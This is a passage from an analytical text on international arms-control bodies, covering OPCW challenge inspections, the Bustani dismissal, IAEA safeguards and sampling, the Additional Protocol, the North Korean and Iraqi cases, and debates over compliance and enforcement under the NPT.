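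In the 29 years since the Convention came into force, no state has requested a challenge inspection. The reason is probably the risk to the accuser rather than the voting rule, which favours whoever asks. The accuser must share information that may reveal what its spies and satellites can find out. The accused state has time to move equipment and may shield secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, so inspectors might find nothing even at a site that violates the Convention. The accuser would then look foolish, and the accused could claim to have been cleared. The accused might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser's plants.

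Governments have milder options too. A member can ask another to explain a suspicious activity, and the other must answer within ten days. In 2014, as Findlay describes, the OPCW set up a fact-finding mission in Syria with the government's agreement, which avoided a formal challenge.

*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) argues that governments gave up too much by avoiding a challenge inspection. The United States and its allies launched airstrikes on Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma in April 2018. The article questions the choice of one target and argues that the coalition should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection would have been a far less dangerous way to test a suspicion, although the Syrian government could still have obstructed the inspectors.

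Some officials and analysts worry that an inspection right nobody uses will stop deterring anyone. Fear of a challenge may have discouraged some cheating, but there is no good way to tell. The record does show that making an inspection hard to block is not enough if only governments can ask for it. When the IAEA's secretariat seeks a special inspection, no single government has to make the accusation, although the secretariat may still be reluctant to confront a member.

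### Putting numbers on delegation and pooling

*Measuring International Authority* (2017), by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and their colleagues, describes a method for comparing the authority of international organisations. They used the organisations' written rules to score different decisions separately, such as admitting and suspending members, amending the founding treaty, setting the budget and making policy.

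To measure delegation, they asked whether people who do not take orders from governments, such as a secretariat's staff, can make proposals or decisions. They also counted the power of courts and tribunals to settle disputes. To measure pooling, they asked whether governments decide by majority or each keep a veto, whether the decision binds them, and whether it takes effect only in states that ratify it. They averaged the answers into one score for delegation and another for pooling.

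By these criteria, parties to the BWC have pooled very little, since they decide by consensus, and have delegated almost nothing to their small support unit. IAEA members have gone further on both counts. Their Board can decide by majority vote, and their secretariat drafts the budget and can request inspections. The OPCW's members have also accepted majority decisions, but their Council requires a larger majority.

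Averages across members or decisions can hide what matters most in a crisis. In the Security Council, 188 of the UN's 193 members have in effect pooled their authority, while the five with a veto have kept theirs. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for challenge inspections makes it unusually hard for a hostile Executive Council to stop inspectors, but it covers only one decision among many, so it would have little effect on an average. Written rules also show little about how much pressure a powerful government can put on the staff.

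### Appointing and removing a director-general

The IAEA's Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval. Wasil and colleagues report that a candidate needs two-thirds of the Board. The Statute does not limit the number of terms, and it places the Director General under the Board's "authority" and "control". The OPCW's conference appoints the Director-General for four years on the Council's recommendation, and can renew the term once. A director-general who hopes for another term has a reason to please the governments that will vote on it, and the OPCW's limit removes that reason during a second term. Both treaties forbid staff to take instructions from any government and bar governments from trying to influence them.

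José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, the members reappointed him by acclamation until 2005. By early 2002 the United States, which paid 22 per cent of the budget according to Brugger (2002), wanted him out. In March it circulated 30 complaints about how he ran the organisation. According to an Associated Press report in the Sun Journal, John Bolton, a senior American official, met Bustani in The Hague and asked him to resign. When he refused, a former OPCW official recalled, Bolton said something like "Now we'll do it the other way" and walked out.

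The United States first went to the OPCW's Executive Council. *Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies, records that 17 members supported a motion of no confidence, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion fell 11 votes short of the 28 required, though the same vote would have been a comfortable majority on the IAEA's Board.

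The United States then called a special session of the full conference, where abstentions do not count. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) lists 48 states in favour of dismissal, seven against and 43 abstaining. With 55 states voting yes or no, 37 votes in favour would have been enough to remove him. The 48 supporters were only a third of the organisation's 145 members at the time. Before the vote, three ambassadors had calculated that the dismissal would cost the OPCW €217,335.12.

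The two sides explained the removal differently. The American delegation, in a speech that the Acronym Institute (2002) published, accused Bustani of abandoning "transparency", "responsibility" and "judgement". Bustani warned that removing him would set a dangerous precedent for the independence of international officials. He later said that Washington wanted him gone because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Convention, which could have led to OPCW inspections there before the 2003 war. Poor management and a wish to silence him could both explain the removal, and the vote does not show which weighed more. The tribunal did remark that members had reappointed him by acclamation despite their supposed doubts about his management.

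Bustani asked the tribunal to overturn his dismissal. The OPCW replied that the tribunal could not hear the case, because a Director-General was not a staff member and the conference had made a political decision. The tribunal held that he was an international civil servant like the people he managed, and in July 2003 it set the dismissal aside. It reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure only if governments cannot end the term whenever they choose. It awarded him his lost pay and €50,000 in other damages. He had asked for €1 million in such damages and promised to give it to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries.

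Lawyers have disagreed about whether the tribunal went too far. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* welcomes the ruling as support for the autonomy of international organisations. *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* is more cautious, because a director-general is both an employee and the head of a political organisation, and a court that protects the employee may overrule the member states. The objection has force, because states that cannot remove a failing director have lost an important check on the staff. The Convention has no procedure for dismissing a director-general. A designer could meet both concerns by including a dismissal procedure with stated grounds, a hearing and a high voting threshold.

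The ruling came too late to give Bustani his job back, because the conference had appointed Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina almost a year earlier. A government that can gather enough votes may therefore accept an award of damages in order to remove a director it dislikes. But it can fail to get the votes. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's Director General, who had disputed its claims about Iraqi nuclear weapons. It found too little support and dropped its opposition, and ElBaradei stayed until 2009.

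## Detecting violations

When Mohamed ElBaradei disputed American claims about Iraq in 2003, he could rely on his inspectors, who had returned to the country the previous November and found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. In the 1980s his agency had inspected Iraq regularly but missed a programme that did exist. Its inspectors mostly checked material that Iraq had declared, whereas in 2003 they could go almost anywhere.

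*Verification* means checking whether a party keeps its obligations, using declarations, inspections, sampling and sensors. The IAEA's system, called *safeguards*, is the oldest and most exact run by any international body.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the NPT, a state without nuclear weapons accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes. It first declares what it has to the IAEA and sends the design of each nuclear plant, which inspectors compare with the building. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), full safeguards start only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they do not cover mines. A state may take material out of safeguards to power a submarine if it first makes an arrangement with the IAEA.

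The plant's operator then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does. At least once a year or so, staff measure everything in the plant and compare the result with the books:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

At most reactors, there should be no difference between the recorded and measured amounts of material, because the fuel comes in assemblies that an inspector can count. At plants that handle powder, liquid or gas, the accounts never balance exactly, because some material sticks to the pipes and every measurement has an error. The glossary puts the expected uncertainty at 0.2 per cent for an enrichment plant and 1 per cent for a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. If such a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1 per cent is 80 kg, which is enough for several bombs, so a government could take enough for one bomb and the accounts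 might still look normal.

Seals and cameras help inspectors keep track of nuclear material between visits. An inspector who has measured a container can seal it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, nobody needs to measure the contents again. Cameras record whether anyone has moved fuel. Together they give the inspectorate *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where the material is. If the record breaks, inspectors have to find and measure the material again to rebuild it. They have not been able to do this for Iran's enriched uranium since the attacks on its nuclear sites in 2025.

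During an inspection, the Agency's staff compare the plant's records with the state's reports, count items and measure some of them. Used fuel under water gives off a faint blue glow, which inspectors can detect from above the pool with a special viewer, so they can spot a dummy assembly. Other instruments count neutrons or gamma rays. Inspectors also send small samples to the Agency's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Inspectors have to allow for tricks such as forged records or material borrowed from another plant for the visit.

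Inspectors use environmental sampling to look for undeclared nuclear activities. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory tests the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. A few particles can show that someone enriched uranium further than the operator admits, but not who did it or where. When inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran in 2003, the government blamed second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. Tests on Pakistani parts later supported that explanation for most of the particles.

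Every year the IAEA's secretariat draws a conclusion about each state and reports it to the Board. For many states, it can conclude only that the nuclear material they declared stayed in peaceful use. For some, it can conclude that *all* their nuclear material did, which requires evidence that they are not hiding anything.

### How much material, and how soon

An inspectorate must decide how large a loss it needs to be able to detect. The IAEA uses the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At 60 per cent enrichment, about 42 kg of uranium contains one significant quantity. These amounts allow for waste during manufacture, but they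 are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

The Agency also has *timeliness goals*, which set how soon it should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity of material. They depend on how much work the material would need before it could go into a bomb. The table compares the Agency's traditional goals with the glossary's estimates of conversion time, which assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs.

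| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert it into bomb components | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as unused oxides or other compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
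| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the Agency's guideline that detection time should roughly match conversion time, which is how long it takes to turn nuclear material into weapon components. Monthly inspections don't meet that guideline for the most dangerous material. A government that removed plutonium metal the day after an inspection could shape it into components well before the next one. Inspectors could come more often, or watch by camera from Vienna, but other governments would still have only days to respond.

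### How many items to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose items at random. Suppose a store holds *N* cans of plutonium oxide, and a government would have to empty *d* of them to obtain one significant quantity. It fills the empty cans with something harmless. If the inspectors accept a chance *b* of missing all the false cans, the number they should check is

*n* = *N* × (1 − *b*^(1/*d*))

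If inspectors check a fraction *n*/*N* of the cans, they miss any given false can with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, and they miss all *d* false cans with probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. Setting that equal to *b* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

Say there are 200 cans with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each. A government would have to empty five to get 8 kg, so *d* = 5. If the inspectors accept a 10 per cent chance of missing the diversion, *b* = 0.1. The fifth root of 0.1 is about 0.631, so they would have to check *n* = 200 × (1 − 0.631), or about 74 cans. If they accepted a 50 per cent chance, they would have to check about 26. If a single can held a whole significant quantity, they would have to check 180 to keep the chance of missing it at 10 per cent.

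The formula is an approximation, because the odds for the remaining cans change slightly each time an inspector checks one. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact method needs the same number of samples or up to three fewer. In this example both methods give 74.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes all items weigh the same. In *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, Jaech and Donoho (1989) pointed out that this is rarely exactly true and suggested an adjustment. If a few cans were heavier than the others, a government might need to empty only four. The same 74 checks would then miss the diversion about 15 per cent of the time.

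A government could also take a little from many cans. If it removed a fifth of the plutonium from each of 25 cans, the inspectors would need to check only 18, but a quick test for empty cans would no longer be enough. They would need an instrument precise enough to detect a 20 per cent shortfall in a can.

These odds apply only to the cans in the store, so opening more cans would not help inspectors find material that a government never declared.

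### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check Iraq's declared reactor fuel, while Iraqi scientists worked on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site. The scientists used large electromagnetic machines of a kind that the United States had given up soon after the Second World War. The American consultants of 1946 had worried that a country might cheat by using a new method that inspectors would not recognise.

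The programme came to light after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and the Security Council ordered it to admit inspectors. The IAEA handled nuclear weapons, and a new UN body, UNSCOM, handled biological and chemical weapons and missiles. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes that Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme, and parts of the nuclear one, even from these inspectors until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

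Iraq's safeguards agreement had always covered all its nuclear material, declared or not. The Agency had to look for hidden material but had few means of doing so, and it routinely checked whether declarations were correct, not whether they were complete. In 1993 it began a programme to change this. It could introduce some measures under its existing powers. For those that needed states' consent, the Board approved a model agreement in 1997, the *Additional Protocol*.

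A state that adopts the protocol declares much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear fuel cycle research, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit places beyond the declared plants, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there. While inspecting a site, they can ask to see another building on it with two hours' notice. The Agency uses all this to judge whether a state is hiding anything. In 1999 it concluded for the first time that a state was not.

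In return, the Agency can inspect a state's declared plants less intensively once it is confident that the state has no hidden material, because a state without a secret conversion plant has less use for stolen fuel. The disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace reports that 69 states without nuclear weapons were under this lighter regime by the end of 2021. According to an IAEA brochure from about that time, 136 states had an Additional Protocol in force.

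The IAEA's Additional Protocol has produced at least one clear result. In 2004, while making its first declarations under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium four years earlier. But the protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline to sign it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

### A refused inspection in North Korea

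North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, only once. The Agency's laboratory analysed samples from the plant and found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite photographs showed attempts to disguise two buildings at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to store waste from the separation.

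In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection of both buildings. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. The Board supported Blix's request after seeing the photographs. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which lets a member withdraw with three months' notice. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in April. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, but the inspectors never got into the two buildings on the terms Blix had asked for. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

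Safeguards had worked quite well for detection. Within a year of the first inspections, a few samples had exposed a false declaration, and other governments had learned a lot from the refusal itself. The right to enter was much less useful, because the Agency could not use it against a government that was ready to leave the treaty. This experience seems to have made officials cautious. After Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, Syria allowed one visit and then refused others for years. The Agency concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor, but did not ask for a special inspection.

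### Chemical plants and declared stockpiles

Inspectors of chemical weapons cannot rely on accounting to the same extent, because ordinary industry uses thousands of tonnes of some ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, which states may make only in tiny amounts. Schedule 2 contains important weapons ingredients with modest industrial uses. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used as a choking gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

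Each state declares the plants that make or use listed chemicals above certain amounts, as well as many that make no listed chemicals but could be adapted to do so. The OPCW chooses some of these plants for inspection. It gives two days' notice to plants declared for chemicals on the second list and five days' notice to those declared for chemicals on the third. Inspectors tour the plant, examine its records, and check that its equipment fits the declared purpose and that it isn't making anything on the first list. They can analyse samples on the spot, and to protect trade secrets they can set their software to identify only chemicals relevant to the Convention.

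The 210 industry inspections planned for 2026 will cover only a small share of the several thousand chemical plants subject to inspection. An owner who cheated would probably avoid a visit in any one year, and five days' notice is long enough to clean a reactor vessel. The inspections probably do more to keep honest companies careful about their records than to catch a determined government.

Declared weapons are much easier to verify. Inspectors count the shells and containers, seal the stores, and watch while the owner burns or neutralises the contents. Wasil and colleagues note that the OPCW also oversees the destruction of the plants that made the weapons. The OPCW has verified the elimination of more weapons than any other international body. The total for all countries reached more than 72,000 tonnes in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stock.

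The destruction of chemical weapons has covered only what states declared, and Assad's Syria seems to have left out many sites. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017, less than six months before the Novichok attack in Salisbury. Britain blames Russia for the attack, but Russia denies responsibility.

### When openness is dangerous

A government may turn inspectors away to protect military secrets, even when it is not hiding a violation. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, argue that this explains why states so rarely agree to limit their weapons. An arms race is expensive for both sides, and they could usually avoid the expense by agreeing to limits. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they fail to agree, because each side could let the other inspect its weapons. But an inspector looking for banned missiles may also learn where the air defences are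 weak.

Coe and Vaynman put this into a model in which one state might arm in secret and a rival monitors it. In any period, a secret effort has a chance *s* of succeeding, which the rival would then notice. If it has not yet succeeded, the rival detects it with probability *t*. Let *R* be the most that the agreement can offer the first state for complying, *W* what it would gain from new weapons compared with being caught, and *k* the cost of trying. Leaving out an allowance for delay, it complies if

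[*s* + *t*(1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *s* × *W* − *k*

With the invented figures *s* = 0.1, *R* = 20, *W* = 100 and *k* = 2, the right-hand side is 8, and the left-hand side reaches 8 when *t* is one in three. The two states can agree without inspectors if spies and satellites already give the rival that chance, but if the chance is only one in five, the first state has to allow inspections.

A state can also reveal so much that its rival would do better to attack, or to build weapons aimed at the weaknesses it has found, than to keep the agreement. If this happens before *t* reaches one in three, no level of inspection satisfies both sides. The model implies that if inspectors learned only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

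Iraq is the most striking of these cases. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet kept obstructing inspectors until they left in December 1998 and let none back until November 2002. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites connected with Saddam Hussein's safety, such as his palaces and the offices of the security service that guarded him. That service had also been in charge of hiding the weapons, so inspectors had good reason to go there. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether letting inspectors in would endanger the regime. American leaders mostly took his resistance as proof that he had weapons.

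Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this dilemma, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the United States would not have invaded in 2003. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and an American government that wanted him gone might not have settled for disarmament. By early 2003 inspectors were back and could enter even his palaces, but the United States still invaded.

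Their second case is the period between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Anyone could see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on aircraft and soldiers would have required them, and Britain resisted because inspectors would have discovered how few military supplies it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany, might then have stopped believing that promise.

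During the Cold War, a proposed freeze on nuclear weapons failed in 1964, but a similar negotiation succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space. In the early 1980s the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they could not accept such inspections at their own secret plants either, and the two countries agreed to narrower ones in the 1987 treaty.

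The arms races in these three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not how much of the spending was due to fear of inspection. Trachtenberg (2025) offers a rival explanation in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that China and Russia want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, so the two sides have no common goal for an agreement to serve. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the milder point that rivals have to want a deal before verification matters. The 1987 treaty could be explained by either reduced fear of inspection or a greater desire for a deal. Soviet leaders became less worried about inspectors around the time Mikhail Gorbachev was seeking better relations with the West, and it is hard to say which mattered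 more.

### Letting inspectors see less

Under *managed access*, a state lets inspectors into a sensitive site but limits what they see to protect its secrets. It may cover equipment, lock away papers, switch off computer screens, or let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of seeing them all. Both the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention allow this. It works best when the forbidden object is large or leaves traces, since covering a control panel will not hide a row of centrifuges. It works badly when a legitimate secret and a violation would look alike, because inspectors then have to decide whether a locked door is ordinary caution or an attempt to hide a violation.

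A sensor can be designed to collect less information than a human inspector would. The 1987 treaty banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed a similar type made at the same factory. The Americans devised a sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the technical details of the permitted one. People who hope to verify how others use AI chips are looking for something similar. Both sides need to examine such a device before they can trust it, the host to make sure it doesn't record more than it should and the inspectors to make sure the host hasn't tampered with it. Better satellites avoid this problem, but they can't see inside buildings.

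States can also give the job to inspectors who work for neither side and report only whether a state has complied. The IAEA and the OPCW are built on this idea. In principle it removes the danger, as Coe and Vaynman acknowledge, but only if both sides believe that the inspectors are impartial and that no intelligence service has infiltrated the team. Iraq had reason to suspect infiltration. The IAEA lets a state reject individual inspectors, which offers some protection against spies but also lets the state exclude the best inspectors.

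Argentina and Brazil were once suspicious of each other's nuclear programmes. Since the early 1990s they have run a joint agency that inspects both countries' plants alongside the IAEA. Each country's inspectors visit the other's plants, so each side reveals as much as it learns. This suits neighbours of similar strength who no longer expect to fight, but it would have done little for Saddam Hussein, who had no prospect of inspecting the United States in return.

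## Winning compliance with benefits, help and peer review

Argentina and Brazil let each other's inspectors in because both governments had come to want the arrangement. Many scholars believe that most treaties work in roughly this way, with governments signing because they expect to benefit and usually needing help more than punishment when they fall short. Critics reply that this holds only for treaties that require little of governments. How much coercive power an international body needs depends partly on who is right.

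### The case for help and dialogue

*On Compliance* (1993) made the best-known case for helping states to comply. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, lawyers who had both served in American administrations, assumed that states tend to keep their treaties, but doubted that anyone could measure how often. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a compliance rate. They gave three reasons why their assumption was plausible. Officials have no time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so they mostly follow the rules they have. Governments also shape a treaty during years of negotiation and need not sign one that goes against their interests. Once a government has signed, most of its officials feel obliged to keep to the treaty.

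On this view, a state that breaks a rule has usually not decided to cheat. The rule may be unclear. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, prohibited import quotas. In the Nixon years, American lawyers worked around the ban by arranging for Japanese steelmakers to limit their own exports "voluntarily", and it was arguable whether this broke the agreement. A state may also lack the means to comply. By 1991, only about half of the members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, had fully reported their use of the chemicals it controls. Most of the others were developing countries without the expertise to collect the figures. Some changes also take years, so a state may look like a violator when it is still partway through making them.

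The remedies that follow are clearer rules, money, technical advice and openness about who is doing what. Chayes and Chayes thought sanctions were too costly, too hard to organise and too uncertain in effect to be much use. They compared treaties to speed limits. American police tolerate drivers who go perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, because the aim is to keep violations at an acceptable level, not to eliminate them.

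Patience backed by pressure helped resolve a dispute over nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 km from the nearest border, although a 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed such radars only on the edge of a country's territory. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and agreed to remove the radar. The United States had also made progress on future arms agreements depend on resolving the violation, so the Soviet Union risked losing agreements it wanted.

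Chayes and Chayes write in a footnote that systems which depend on extensive coercion are "rightly regarded as authoritarian and unjust". That overgeneralizes, since a body with heavy penalties can still be accountable for how it uses them.

### The case for enforcement

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a good record under existing treaties may be a poor guide to compliance with more demanding ones. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She finds equally few wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsing is a waste of money. She has not noticed that the orchestras in that district now play easier pieces. Governments likewise tend to avoid treaties they would be likely to break.

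They argued that what matters is a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. They illustrated this with a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more if only the other does. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. If one state cheats, the other can punish it by suspending the agreement for a time. For a cut of 5 per cent, a suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating. A cut of about 37 per cent requires the threat of permanent cancellation, and even that cannot deter cheating on deeper cuts. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assumed. In the deterrence calculation from the first section, *p* × *L* > *G*, a deeper treaty raises *G*, the gain from cheating, so the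 expected punishment has to rise as well.

Their evidence came from arms control and trade. The first agreement on strategic nuclear arms, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what the two superpowers already had or were building. The second, in 1979, left room for their weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Neither agreement gave either side much reason to cheat. Governments had long been able to block GATT rulings against themselves. When they agreed on much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also strengthened enforcement, so that rulings and retaliation now go ahead unless every member objects. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention also go ahead by default.

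The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was unusually ambitious, and several governments broke it. They could hide a warship's true weight more easily than the ship itself. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent heavier than Japan announced. Downs and colleagues also cite two American aircraft carriers of almost 36,000 tons, above the limit of 33,000. This is a weaker example, because the US Navy relied on a clause that allowed an extra 3,000 tons for protection against air and submarine attack. Chayes and Chayes could fairly have called it a dispute over an unclear rule.

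Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. The rules then changed to require separate tanks for ballast water. These cost money and took up cargo space, yet almost every owner installed them. Supporters of the managerial view credit the ease of checking the rule, since an inspector can see in port whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that a port could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The two explanations depend on each other, since ports could use the penalty only because the violation was so easy to prove.

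They conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They also suspected that the most effective enforcement is usually decentralised, with individual governments retaliating against a violator. So even if a deep treaty needs coercion, the coercion need not come from an international body.

### Weighing the two

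The managerial view predicts that states with weak administrations will break the most rules and that help will reduce violations, while the enforcement view predicts that violations will cluster where compliance is burdensome and that penalties will reduce them. In *Paths to Compliance*, Tallberg (2002) found both patterns in the European Union. The EU pays poorer regions to adjust, gives new members extra time and issues guidance on unclear rules. If a government still falls short, the European Commission negotiates with it, then takes it to court, and can then seek a financial penalty. Tallberg argues that the two approaches work best together, because governments take advice more seriously when a court case may follow. But the EU has an independent prosecutor and a court whose judgments national courts apply, and hardly any other international body has either.

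Help and clear rules are not always enough. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol set precise air pollution limits for European countries and gave them about ten years to comply, but several still missed their targets.

Global Strategy Lab's *GSL publishes groundbreaking global legal epidemiological research* describes a broader test, in which researchers reviewed every quantitative evaluation of treaties they could find, 224 studies in total. They found that only trade and finance treaties made measurable progress towards their aims. They also compared procedures for complaints, oversight, transparency and enforcement, and only enforcement was associated with better results. This favours Downs and colleagues, though governments may add enforcement to the treaties they already care about. The review also found that successful treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal, which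 seems closer to Chayes and Chayes's view. Penalties are also unusually easy to arrange in trade, because a country that loses sales can raise its own tariffs, but it has no similarly convenient response to a neighbour that produces anthrax.

Which of the two views fits better depends more on the state than on the treaty. Giving up nuclear weapons was a shallow commitment for most members of the NPT, which had no plans to build any, but a very deep one for a few. Dialogue alone was not always enough. Chayes and Chayes cite the high rate of compliance with the NPT, but they also report that American pressure in the 1970s ended work on plants in South Korea and Taiwan that could have separated plutonium.

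### The nuclear bargain

The NPT, in force since 1970, lets five states keep their bombs because they had tested one before 1967. The other members gave up the bomb and accepted safeguards in return for a promise that they could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. The treaty also committed all its members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. For many governments, a greater benefit was probably that their neighbours gave up the bomb too.

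Peaceful technology has turned out to be a fairly weak reward for joining. Many members never wanted a reactor, and those that did had to buy one from a foreign company at the usual price. States outside the treaty could sometimes get the same benefits. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India, which had tested weapons and never joined the treaty, from their rule against selling to countries that do not put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Supporters argued that this brought more Indian reactors under inspection. The exemption also showed other governments that a state could stay out of the treaty and still get some of its benefits.

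The promise to disarm has no deadline. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, largely because the Cold War ended. But all five nuclear powers still have weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

It is hard to know how much the bargain achieved. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that only North Korea has ever withdrawn, and that no state has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea is a partial exception to the second claim, because it began separating plutonium while it was a member. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 statistical studies with conflicting results. States that did not want a bomb had little to lose by joining, so the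 members' good record may partly reflect which states chose to join.

Other states also tried to win North Korea's compliance with benefits. In 1994, after the dispute over special inspections, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and two modern reactors, of a type less convenient for making bombs. The freeze at the Yongbyon complex held for eight years, monitored by IAEA inspectors, but construction of the reactors fell far behind schedule. In October 2002, American officials accused North Korea of having a secret programme to enrich uranium. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT.

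North Korea claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice to leave the treaty, because it had already served the rest in 1993. The other members have never agreed on whether this was valid, and chairs of later meetings avoided the question by keeping North Korea's nameplate themselves. Payment had stopped new plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which was valuable, but it had not changed what the government wanted. The treaty also lets a state that leaves keep everything it learned and bought as a member. A new body could at least require in its supply contracts that buyers return equipment if they withdraw.

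### Three review conferences without agreement

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. They failed to agree on one in 2015, 2022 and 2026.

The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) explains what went wrong each time. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. That dispute went back to 1995, when members made the treaty permanent and called for a zone in the region free of these weapons. Many Arab governments regarded the zone as part of what they were due in return for agreeing, and they had little left to bargain with once the treaty no longer needed renewing. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine.

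In May 2026, after four weeks of talks among 130 states, Iran was the main obstacle to agreement. The final draft declared that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire" nuclear weapons, and diplomats said the American delegation insisted on naming the country. Iran refused to accept this. It also complained that the final draft had dropped an earlier draft's condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the draft to the members because he could see that they would not agree. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

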